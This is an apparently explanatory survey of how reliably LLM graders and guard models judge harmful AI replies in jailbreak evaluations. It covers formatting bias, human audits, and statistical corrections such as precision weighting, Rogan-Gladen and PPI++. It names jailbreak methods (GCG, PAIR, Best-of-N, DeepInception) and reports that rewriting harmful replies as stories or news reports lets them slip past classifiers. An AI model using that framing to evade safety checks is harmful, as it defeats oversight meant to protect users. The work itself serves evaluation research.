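In the markdown test, neither answer was better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked graders to pick the correct solution when the wrong one had more elaborate formatting. For each of 500 math problems, they had Llama 3.3 70B present the wrong solution like a textbook, with typeset equations, step headings and a boxed result. The correct solution was in plain text.

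The researchers then tried three remedies: adding a warning about formatting bias to the grader's prompt, giving the grader feedback from a separate model trained to detect bias, and having the grader critique its own first verdict and decide again, which they call *self-debiasing*. The table converts their accuracy figures into mistakes out of 500.

| Grader | Standard prompt | Warning | Separate critic | Self-debiasing |
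|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 27 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 44 | 46 | 57 | 22 |

Even with the standard prompt, the graders chose the polished wrong solution in only 2% to 9% of cases. When one answer is clearly wrong, correctness usually outweighs presentation. Yin and colleagues didn't report how often the graders failed when both solutions were in plain text, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with formatting.

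Self-debiasing halved Gemma's mistakes, which is too large a drop to be chance. Claude's mistakes fell from 12 to 8, which could easily be chance. When asked to look for "any systematic bias" with no mention of formatting, Claude made 13 mistakes, about as many as with the standard prompt.

The warning about formatting didn't help any of the three graders, although a warning about fake citations raised Gemma's accuracy from 51% to 75% in another part of the study. A grader can ignore a citation once warned that it proves nothing. In the formatting test, the grader also had to find the error in the math, and the warning doesn't help with that.

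### How a bullet preference can depend on the test

A measured format preference can also come partly from the test material. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) gave three graders two copies of the same factual answer, one with a bullet symbol in front, and asked which was more faithful to a source text. The table gives the share of cases in which each grader chose the bulleted copy.

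| Grader | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek seems to judge bullets unfavorably in short answers and favorably in long ones. The short Turkish answers were cut off after about two words because a length limit meant for one-letter verdicts accidentally applied to the model that wrote them as well. Ballı noticed this only after reading the answers, because larger samples and a follow-up experiment had made other false results from the same data look more convincing.

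Length may not explain the whole change, because the short Turkish answers came from DeepSeek and the long ones from Gemini, and the two sets also differ in whether the answers are complete. A better test would add bullets to short and long versions of the same answer.

The two copies also always appeared in the same order. Gemini's score of 0% could mean that it is biased against bullets, or that it always picks the same position when two texts are nearly identical. Showing each pair in both orders would separate these explanations, as the reversed copies did in *Judging the Judges*. A researcher who tests harm graders with bullet points should do the same and use replies as long as those in the benchmark.

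### Would polish make a harmful reply look safer?

All these graders judged quality or correctness. In harmfulness grading, a preference for polished answers could affect grades in either direction. On the *responsibility account*, a tidy layout and professional tone resemble official advice, so a grader might take them as signs of a responsible author and flag the reply less often. On the *competence account*, the same features make instructions look more expert and complete, so the grader flags them more often.

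The existing evidence doesn't settle the question. The HarmBench classifier missed more harmful replies when they were written in the style of a news report, which fits the responsibility account, but the style hardly affected the other three graders in that experiment. The markdown preference was strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. That fits the competence account, since instructions for a crime are closer to a technical answer than to creative writing. The competence account also seems more likely when a rubric defines harm as usable help, because the grader then has to judge how good the instructions are. The effect may be different for a guard model, depending on how the harmful examples in its training data were formatted.

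The size of the effect is also hard to predict, because most of the quality studies used pairwise comparisons, while a harm grader usually judges each reply separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested both methods on four open-weight models. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of preferences in pairwise comparisons, but only 9% when the grader scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In a second test, where both answers followed all the instructions equally well, the graders gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

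*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar gap between scores and direct comparisons. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini gave pairs of answers average scores less than 0.4 points apart on a ten-point scale. In direct comparisons, the models still picked winners, but they often changed their choice when the comparison was repeated.

Suppose polish makes a reply look 0.2 logits more harmful. A grader that compares the polished and plain versions side by side might call the polished one more harmful every time. If the grader judged each reply separately, polish would raise its chance of flagging a borderline reply only from 50% to 55%.

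A researcher could test which account is right by giving harm graders plain and polished versions of the same replies and asking for a separate verdict on each. If polish makes replies seem responsible, graders will miss more harmful replies and raise fewer false alarms on harmless ones when the replies are polished than when they are plain. If it makes them seem competent, the opposite will happen. The two effects could also cancel out, so the researcher should vary tone and structure separately. One version could have a professional tone but no headings or steps, and another could have numbered steps in casual language.

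Instructions that don't work would make an especially useful test. A working method may deserve a higher harm grade when its steps are numbered. But a method for opening a locked car that fails doesn't help a thief, whether the write-up is polished or plain, so a rubric about usable help should give both versions a low grade. The polished version will get a higher harm grade than the plain one if the competence account is right, and a lower grade if the responsibility account is right and the plain version's grade isn't already the lowest possible.

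A researcher could also ask graders which version in each pair of working instructions is safer and which would be more useful to the person asking. The competence account predicts that graders will choose the polished version as more useful and the other as safer. If they choose the polished version for both, they are treating polish as a sign of responsibility.

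## Human checks of graders on jailbreak outputs

Jailbreak outputs are replies to harmful requests that someone has reworked to get past a model's safety training. They are often rambling, evasive or only half compliant, which makes them harder to grade than the clear refusals and clear violations in many test sets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues audited graders on such replies using 6,642 human labels. They concluded that graders do only slightly better on average than a coin flip. That is true of the replies they tested, which were an unusually hard selection.

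### The labels

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and collected replies from four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five conditions: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. The four graders were the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

People rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies themselves. Labelers hired through Labelbox labeled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

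People judged 1,437 replies harmful, which is 22% of the total. The paper gives 78%, apparently because the percentages for harmful and harmless replies were swapped. It also reports fewer replies at each higher rating, which fits 22%.

To test accuracy, the researchers drew a balanced set of 2,746 replies. Half the replies for each combination of tested model and condition were harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

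### Accuracy near 50%

The HarmBench classifier was right 59% of the time, JailJudge 56%, Llama Guard 3 54% and Aegis-Guard 51%. Accuracy also varied across the 20 combinations of condition and tested model. Under direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. With an average of only 137 replies per combination, this gap is about twice its standard error. It is weak evidence about these two models in particular, because the researchers picked it out as a striking example.

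A grader can have low accuracy just because its cut-off is in the wrong place. The *area under the curve* doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B's replies, JailJudge's area ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG. Correcting JailJudge for strictness would therefore have helped little, since that works like moving the cut-off.

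Mistakes in the human labels can't explain these results. If one label in 20 were wrong at random, about a fifth of the replies labeled harmful would really be harmless, because harmless replies were much more common. A perfect grader would still score about 90% on the balanced set.

### Replies that another grader had flagged

People saw only replies that a fifth automated grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had given a harm score above 0.5. Most jailbreak attempts fail, and Best-of-N can produce up to 10,000 replies to a single request, so the researchers filtered the replies to avoid using up the budget on labeling refusals.

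Because of the filter, the pool contains only replies that StrongREJECT rated harmful. StrongREJECT would therefore score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however well it did on ordinary outputs, and so would any grader that always agreed with it. The four graders' scores of 51% to 59% partly measure how much they resemble StrongREJECT.

A grader can do badly on the replies StrongREJECT flags and still be accurate overall. Suppose StrongREJECT marks 900 of 1,000 replies as harmless and flags the other 100. If another grader is right about 99% of the harmless-marked replies and 55% of the flagged ones, its overall accuracy is about 95%.

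The HarmBench classifier did much better on other human-labeled sets. It correctly judged 83% of the 100 replies that Eiras and colleagues used and 88% of a set of 400 that Mu used, which included refusals. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), it correctly judged 90% of 596 replies, though HarmBench's developers had assembled that set to validate this classifier.

Leaving out refusals does not by itself reduce graders to chance accuracy. Mu's second set had no refusals, and a prompted version of StrongREJECT graded about 93% of it correctly. A grader that called every reply a failed jailbreak would have scored 78%. The audit's lower figures are probably due more to selecting replies by StrongREJECT's verdict, and perhaps to the unusual text that some conditions produce.

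In the audit, people judged 78% of the replies flagged by the fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader to be harmless, which is still a problem for anyone who uses it to count successes. The filter doesn't distort this figure, which covers only flagged replies, but the figure does depend on how many replies came from each condition. Nobody labeled the replies StrongREJECT had cleared, so the audit can't show how many harmful replies the grader missed.

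### Compliance without usable content

The human scale measured whether a reply complied with the request, not whether its content was correct. Malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. A grader whose rubric requires usable help would rate that code safe, and the audit would count that rating as a mistake. Some of the apparent leniency may therefore come from a different definition of harm.

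The raters' broad definition of harm explains only the cases where they rated a reply harmful and StrongREJECT did not. StrongREJECT also flagged 5,205 replies that people rated 1 or 2, and a narrower definition would have made that number larger. The line between harmless and harmful was also blurry, because level 2 included replies with incomplete information and level 3 included replies with incomplete instructions.

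### Agreement on wrong verdicts

The researchers also tested whether agreement among the four graders is a sign that they are right. If *q* is the share of graders that call a reply harmful, their agreement score is

concordance = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

The agreement score is 1 when all four graders agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the graders' verdicts usually contradicted the human labels.

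Another test measured how accurate each grader was on replies that the other three had all gotten wrong. The HarmBench classifier was right on 30% of such replies, and the other graders on between 17% and 23%. If graders made mistakes independently, each would have been about as accurate on these replies as it usually is. At most one grader was right on 971 replies, so a majority vote would get them all wrong. Those replies made up 35% of the balanced set, compared with about 24% if the graders' mistakes had been independent.

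The filter probably exaggerates this pattern, because similar graders are likely to make the same mistake on a harmless reply that StrongREJECT scored as harmful. Still, the shared mistakes are an example of error that agreement statistics can't detect.

Schwinn and colleagues also offer an easier benchmark of the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately. Average accuracy on it is 70%. The paper gives the average before this selection as 57% in one place and 53% in another, and the four graders' overall scores average 55%. Part of the improvement is probably luck, since the researchers chose the requests using the same verdicts they used to measure accuracy. The benchmark also leaves out the hard requests, so it provides little information about harms that are difficult to recognize.

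### Multiplying by precision

*Precision* is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. The audit's correction is

corrected attack success rate = reported rate × precision.

Suppose a grader reports success for 80% of requests in condition A and 50% in condition B, and people confirm 30% of the flagged replies in A and 70% in B. The corrected rates are 24% and 35%, so B was more successful. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

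The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful replies that a grader missed. For single replies, the corrected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of harmful replies the grader caught, so it is too low whenever the grader misses any. Gao's results show how much this matters. People had labeled about 45% of the 596 replies harmful, and the published precision and error figures imply these rates:

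| Grader | Harmful replies caught | Precision | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 65% | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 94% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 89% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which flags too many replies, but makes Phi's estimate worse. The two Qwen models miss so many harmful replies that precision hardly matters. These are small chat models with a prompt that Gao didn't tune, so other chat models may catch far more. Correcting for both kinds of error requires human labels for some of the cleared replies as well.

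Precision also falls when a smaller share of replies is harmful. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 80% on the balanced set that Eiras and colleagues used, but would be about 17% if only 5% of the replies were harmful. To correct the harmfulness rate for a given model and condition, a team therefore has to label flagged replies from that same model and condition.

Multiplying the success rate by the grader's precision can correct too much when a request counts as a success if any one of many replies is flagged. If precision is 22% and mistakes are independent, five flagged replies to the same request have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request to be surer that a success is real. The benefit will be smaller than this calculation suggests if the replies resemble each other, since the grader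 may then make the same mistake each time.

### Equal safety, different rates

Even a grader with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which both systems produce harmful replies half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's replies. Their figures imply the error rates in this table:

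| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies graded safe | 24% | 10% |
| Harmless replies graded harmful | 16% | 30% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader. The usual precaution of using the same grader for both systems doesn't prevent it, and neither does collecting more replies.

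Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases that resemble the invented example. In one earlier study, two graders often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader reported success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader reported 64% and 36%. Unless the graders used different definitions of success, at least one of them must have had error rates that differed between the two models.

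Even with a perfect grader, a comparison can also be invalid if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second was allowed a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent replies will be harmful.

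They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each tested model and jailbreak method. This is the right check, but it requires many labeled replies. Estimating a 20% error rate to within 5 points takes about 250. Doing this for both error rates in each of the audit's 20 combinations of model and method would take about 10,000. Half of those would have to be harmful replies, and the audit found only 1,437 harmful replies.

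### Style mixed with content

The audit can't separate the effect of response format on graders from the effect of content, because it didn't test the same content in several formats. The tested models have different writing styles, and some conditions produce distorted text, but the models and conditions also change what the replies contain. The HarmBench classifier may have done worse on Llama 3.1 8B's replies than on Gemma 3 27B's because of their tone or layout, or because more of them were borderline.

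The human scale also partly reflects format. A reply that fully complies gets a 5, but one that largely complies and adds a disclaimer or a fictional frame gets a 4. The yes-or-no analysis counts both as harmful, but when the researchers compared graders' scores with the full five-point scale, a grader that ignored the disclaimer would have agreed less well with people.

The same difficulty arises in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which compared graders on eight jailbreak methods. For DeepInception, a method that produces science-fiction stories, a fine-tuned classifier counted none of the 150 stories as successes, while a Qwen3 model using StrongREJECT's criteria counted 56. The classifier may be lenient toward stories, as three of the four graders in the restyling experiment were, or the stories may contain little that it was trained to treat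 as harmful.

The classifier wasn't more lenient in general, but when the requests were in less common languages, it counted 94 of 150 as successes and the Qwen3 grader counted 4. The two may not have scored the same replies. Nguyen and colleagues found that one tested model merely translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 replies to these requests. They had no human labels for the stories, so the Qwen3 grader's 56 successes could be harm that the classifier missed or false alarms.

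## Methods for correcting grader bias

A team can reduce grader bias by changing the rubric or the panel of graders before grading, or by adjusting the scores afterwards. Rewording the grading prompt takes the least work, but the markdown tests showed that a new prompt can bring a grader closer to human judgments while also making it more sensitive to formatting. Most other methods need replies that people have labeled.

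### A checklist for each request

Most grading prompts use one definition of harm for every request, so the grader has to decide what counts as help with a particular request, such as one about opening a locked car. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a separate checklist for each of the 200 harmful requests in *GuidedBench*. The checklists average 4.3 items, with up to three entities, such as materials or places, and up to three actions that a criminal would need. The grader checks in a single call which items the reply contains, and the score is the share it finds. A reply that covers two of five items scores 40%, whether or not it opens with an apology.

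Grading with a checklist should reduce format bias because the grader looks for specific content instead of forming an overall impression. Huang and colleagues report that disclaimers and educational framing misled earlier graders into calling harmful replies harmless, and that irrelevant text in replies to the DeepInception jailbreak had a similar effect. But they didn't grade the same content in two formats, so we can't tell from their results how much format bias the checklists remove.

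The checklists made graders agree more. Three language models scored each reply, and the variance between their scores was 0.008, which is 82% to 83% lower than the 0.043 to 0.045 for three established grading procedures. Much of this reduction could come from averaging, since a score built from 4.3 independent yes-or-no answers would have 77% less random variance than a single answer.

The checklists also produced fewer false alarms. Among failed replies that only rephrased the request, HarmBench's procedure counted 64% as successful jailbreaks, while the checklists counted 5%. Both figures are approximate because a language model chose these failed replies, and a few contained harmful information.

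Two experts labeled 700 examples to check DeepSeek-V3's grading. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97% of the examples and with the other on 95%, while the experts agreed with each other on 93%. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a grader that marked every checklist item absent would probably agree with the experts about 88% of the time. Replies contained only about 12% of the items on average, and the size of the full dataset suggests that each example was a single item.

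*GuidedBench* scores replies against a checklist, so it misses harmful help that the checklist's writers didn't foresee. A reply that describes a working method that isn't on the list could score zero. All items count equally, and the grader doesn't check whether the information is correct. The strongest attack averaged about 30% of checklist items, which can't be compared with an ordinary attack success rate because that rate is a share of replies.

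### Panels and round-robin grading

A panel reduces the influence of any one grader's strictness, but having every grader score every reply is expensive. CyclicJudge, a method by Zhu and colleagues, shuffles the requests and assigns the replies to the graders in rotation, so each reply needs only one grading call.

A grader's *offset* is the difference between its average score for a tested model and the whole panel's average for that model. By definition, the offsets of all the graders add up to zero. In a complete rotation, every grader scores the same number of replies, so the offsets cancel out in the average. If the last rotation is incomplete, a small error remains, and it shrinks as the number of replies grows.

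The alternatives are to pick a grader at random for each reply, or to have all the graders score fewer replies. Let *r* be the variance between a model's replies to the same request, *s* the variance of the offsets and *e* the remaining variance in scores. For five graders and a fixed number of calls, the error variance is proportional to these sums:

| Assignment | Error variance | Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench |
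|---|---|---|
| All five graders score each reply | 5*r* + *e* | 2.82 |
| One random grader per reply | *r* + *s* + *e* | 2.70 |
| One grader per reply, in rotation | *r* + *e* | 1.75 |

Since variances can't be negative, rotation is never worse than the other two. Across the five tested models on MT-Bench, it had 27% to 40% less error variance than random assignment. Rotation's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 20% of trials, compared with 33% for random assignment and 51% for a single grader.

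These results show how closely rotation reproduces the panel's average, but not whether that average is accurate. Messing has some evidence that better allocation of grading calls also improves accuracy. Using a D study to allocate them raised agreement with human voters on Chatbot Arena by 5.5 percentage points.

Averaging across graders does not remove a bias they share. In Eiras and colleagues' restyling experiment, the four graders flagged an average of 48.5 of the 100 original replies, but only 40.3 of the same replies rewritten as stories. A perfect rotation of graders would reproduce both averages, so a model that wrote stories would still look safer. Panels also weakened the preference for apologies but did not remove it. Rotation does not correct individual verdicts either, since each still depends on which grader read the reply.

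### Adjusting scores for severity

A team can use a Rasch model to replace each reply's average rating with an estimate that adjusts for how strict its raters were. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) demonstrates this with human raters. Fifteen raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four aspects of quality from 1 to 7. The Rasch model included a severity parameter and separate thresholds for each rater.

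The adjustment changed the ranking. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, which was trained on example summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the raters for one of these two models was unusually harsh and mostly used the middle of the scale, so that model's raw average had probably been too low.

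No outside measure of quality shows which ranking is correct, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They fitted the Rasch model separately for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a facet. Separate fits have separate zero points unless something links them, and this could explain part of the new ranking.

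Sunkavalli tested a simpler severity correction, which subtracts the average difference between a grader's scores and human marks on a set of anchor essays from the grader's other scores. On essays outside the anchor set, the typical error fell from 191 to 167 points out of 1,000 with 10 anchors, and to 160 with 100. Also stretching or compressing the grader's scale reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because graders and people disagreed about particular essays.

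At a pass mark of 600, the correction reduced the share of all essays that one severe grader wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but it raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The corrected scores still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

Adjusting for a grader's overall severity does not remove the grader × format interaction, which is the difference in how severely the grader treats each format. Suppose a grader treats lists fairly but is 0.8 logits too lenient toward stories, and the calibration replies are half lists and half stories. Its estimated overall leniency is 0.4 logits. Correcting every reply by that amount makes lists look 0.4 logits too harmful and leaves stories looking 0.4 logits too harmless. The team needs a separate correction for each format, which it can estimate from replies rewritten in different formats if people have confirmed that the harm stayed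 the same.

### Calibrating a guard model's confidence

Guard models usually produce a probability with each verdict. If a guard is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure *expected calibration error*, researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

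Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration error of nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The average error on model replies ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench's Llama classifier, and the guards tended to be overconfident. The error also depended on which model wrote the replies. HarmBench's Mistral classifier had an error of 3.0% on Qwen's replies and 30.1% on Solar's. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers but had less reliable confidence scores.

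The standard remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides the guard's log-odds by a constant estimated from labeled replies. (This constant is unrelated to a language model's temperature setting.) With a constant of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), temperature scaling reduced one guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%.

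Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%, so it changes no verdicts at the usual cut-off. A guard that missed 18 of 50 harmful stories will still miss the same 18. But scaling makes the guard's confidence a better guide to which verdicts a person should check.

*Contextual calibration* can change a guard model's verdicts. It tests whether the model favors "safe" or "unsafe" on an input with no real content, then corrects all the model's probabilities for that bias, without needing labels. Liu and colleagues found it very effective for classifying users' requests, while temperature scaling was more useful for replies. Neither method corrects a bias toward one response format, because both apply the same adjustment to every reply.

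A separate cut-off for each response format could correct format bias. If a guard's scores for stories are 1.3 logits lower than for equally harmful lists, a cut-off of 21% for stories is equivalent to 50% for lists. Finding the right cut-offs requires labeled harmful and harmless replies in each format. The scores also have to vary enough for a new cut-off to matter. One guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When limited to 1% false positives, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

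A guard can have a low calibration error and still miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), OLMo-2 7B had both the lowest overall calibration error and the highest miss rate of the ranked models. The benchmark therefore reports calibration error separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama 3.1 8B, which flags too much, the error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. This split shows the direction of the mistakes but exaggerates the miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated guard can have a large error on harmless items. If it gives some replies a 70% chance of being harmful, 30% of them are harmless, and it is wrong about all of those with 70% confidence.

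A confidence threshold for human review may also fail on new material. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides alone when it is confident and otherwise refers the case to a person or a stronger model. A version without calibration training was accurate on the cases it decided, but it would have referred most cases when the type of input changed.

### Correcting a harm rate with human labels

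A benchmark usually reports a rate, and a team can correct a rate without knowing which individual verdicts are wrong. The reported rate depends on the true rate and the grader's two error rates. Solving that equation for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, named after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

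*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model graders. Unlike multiplying by precision, the correction also adds back the harmful replies the grader missed. But it requires error rates that apply to the replies being graded. In the following example, two models each give harmful replies 20% of the time, and one writes everything as a story. The error rates are those of the HarmBench classifier in Eiras and colleagues' experiment.

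| | Plain replies | Narrative replies |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| False positive rate | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Reported rate | 35.2% | 24.0% |
| Corrected with the plain-reply error rates | 20% | 3% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 20% | 20% |

For the narrative model, the reported rate is 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.14 = 0.24. Correcting it with the plain-reply error rates gives (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.66 = 0.03, while the narrative-reply error rates give the right answer, (0.24 − 0.14) / 0.50 = 0.20. The uncorrected rate is 4 points too high, but the wrong correction gives a rate that is 17 points too low and makes the narrative model look almost seven times as safe as the other one.

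Fiedler (2026) analyzes this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by *J*. In the example, the story format lowers the reported rate by 11.2 points, which becomes an error of 17 points when divided by 0.66. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared correction gave a worse comparison than no correction.

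Fiedler also found the problem in real data. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking that *J* is high enough and similar for both models.

When the bias comes from format, similar values of *J* are not enough to justify applying the plain-reply correction to stories. If the story format made the classifier more lenient but left *J* at 0.66, with a false negative rate of 0.28 and a false positive rate of 0.06, the narrative model's reported rate would be 19.2%, and the plain-reply correction would give −4%. A team should compare the false negative and false positive rates separately between formats.

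Even the right error rates are uncertain when they are estimated from few labels. With Eiras and colleagues' 100 labeled replies, the corrected estimate of 20% has a 95% interval from about 4% to 36%, no matter how many replies the classifier grades. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because most replies are harmless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labels between harmful and harmless replies to shorten the interval.

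### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the grader's rate using a random sample of the tested model's replies that people have labeled. The team subtracts the grader's average error in that sample from its rate on the full set, so the method requires no separate error rates. If the grader flags 24% of the narrative replies in the sample and people consider 20% harmful, the team subtracts 4 percentage points from the grader's rate on the full set of narrative replies.

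This sample has to come from the model being evaluated. On the plain replies, the grader's rate was 15.2 points too high, so using that correction for the narrative model would give 8.8%.

An improved version, PPI++, gives the grader a weight that reflects how informative it is:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate on the other replies − grader's rate in the sample)

When *λ* is 0, the grader has no influence, and when it is 1, the result is ordinary prediction-powered inference. With a very large number of graded replies, the best *λ* is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful minus the share of cleared replies that are. For the narrative model, this is 53% − 9%, or about 0.44. Here are the standard errors if people label 200 random narrative replies and the classifier grades an unlimited number:

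| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points |
| PPI++ | 2.5 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ gives a more precise estimate, but only by about as much as adding 56 human labels would. This classifier isn't accurate enough on stories to replace many human labels.

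Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples and yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ is at least as precise as either of the other corrections. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with human votes for 10% of the comparisons. In some cases, the uncorrected confidence intervals never contained the true win rate. With PPI++, the intervals contained it about as often as intended and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. But each test had only 41 to 49 human votes, and those votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the graders seem to have added little.

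### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test calculates the harm rate the grader would report if the true rate were at the limit, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. It is meant to pass an unsafe model at most 5% of the time.

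Suppose the limit is 25%, and the team converts it using the HarmBench classifier's error rates on plain replies, again estimated from 50 harmful and 50 harmless labels. The converted limit is 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.25 = 38.5%, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the cutoff to about 31% if the classifier grades 10,000 replies. A narrative model with a true rate of 30% is over the limit, but it passes because the classifier reports 29%. With the error rates for stories, the cutoff would have been about 20%, and the model would have failed.

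Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when this test is better than using human labels alone. If the true rate is 20% and the limit is 25%, WildGuard's error rates on the original replies meet the condition, but the HarmBench classifier's don't. The test performed as the theory predicts on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies. However, methods based on prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the safe models.

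These methods have not been tested against a change in format. Feng and colleagues leave separate error rates for different types of response to future work, and Chen and colleagues do the same for differences in style between labeled and unlabeled responses. But Chen and colleagues sketch a version of their method that predicts the human label from both the grader's verdict and features of the response, which could include its format.

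### Controlling for length and style

Regression can adjust for format without labels. The regression predicts each verdict from the tested model, the length of the reply and features such as lists or headings. It then estimates what each tested model's rate would be if all of them wrote in the same style. A length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark, which Zhu and colleagues cite, adjusts for length in quality grading.

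Controlling for response format can remove real differences in harmfulness between models. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes, and for each of two models, 50% of lists and 5% of prose replies are harmful. Model A writes lists 60% of the time because it gives instructions more often, so 32% of its replies are harmful. Model B writes lists 20% of the time, so 14% of its replies are harmful. A regression that controls for format would show the models as equally safe, because it would treat A's greater use of lists as a difference in style.

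Overcorrection can also happen when the format itself makes a reply more harmful. Numbered steps can do this when the rubric measures how usable the help is, and in that case some of the higher score for lists is correct.

Human labels separate the grader's format bias from real differences in harm. If the regression includes the human verdict on each reply, the coefficient for format measures how differently the grader scores lists and prose that people consider equally harmful. Replies rewritten in another format serve the same purpose if people confirm that the labels still apply. Numbered steps may make a reply more harmful without changing its label, so people also need to rate how harmful each version is.

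A single coefficient per format may still be too simple. Eiras and colleagues' error rates imply that the story format made the HarmBench classifier 1.4 logits more lenient on harmful replies and 0.5 logits more lenient on harmless ones. With 50 replies of each kind, this difference could be due to chance, but a regression should let the format's effect differ between harmful and harmless replies.

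### When to repeat a calibration

A calibration applies only to one grader, using one rubric on one kind of material. Updating the grader can change its strictness, as all five updates in Sunkavalli's study did. The largest shift was 133 points. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays reduced the average difference to almost zero, though any one calibration was typically off by 7 points.

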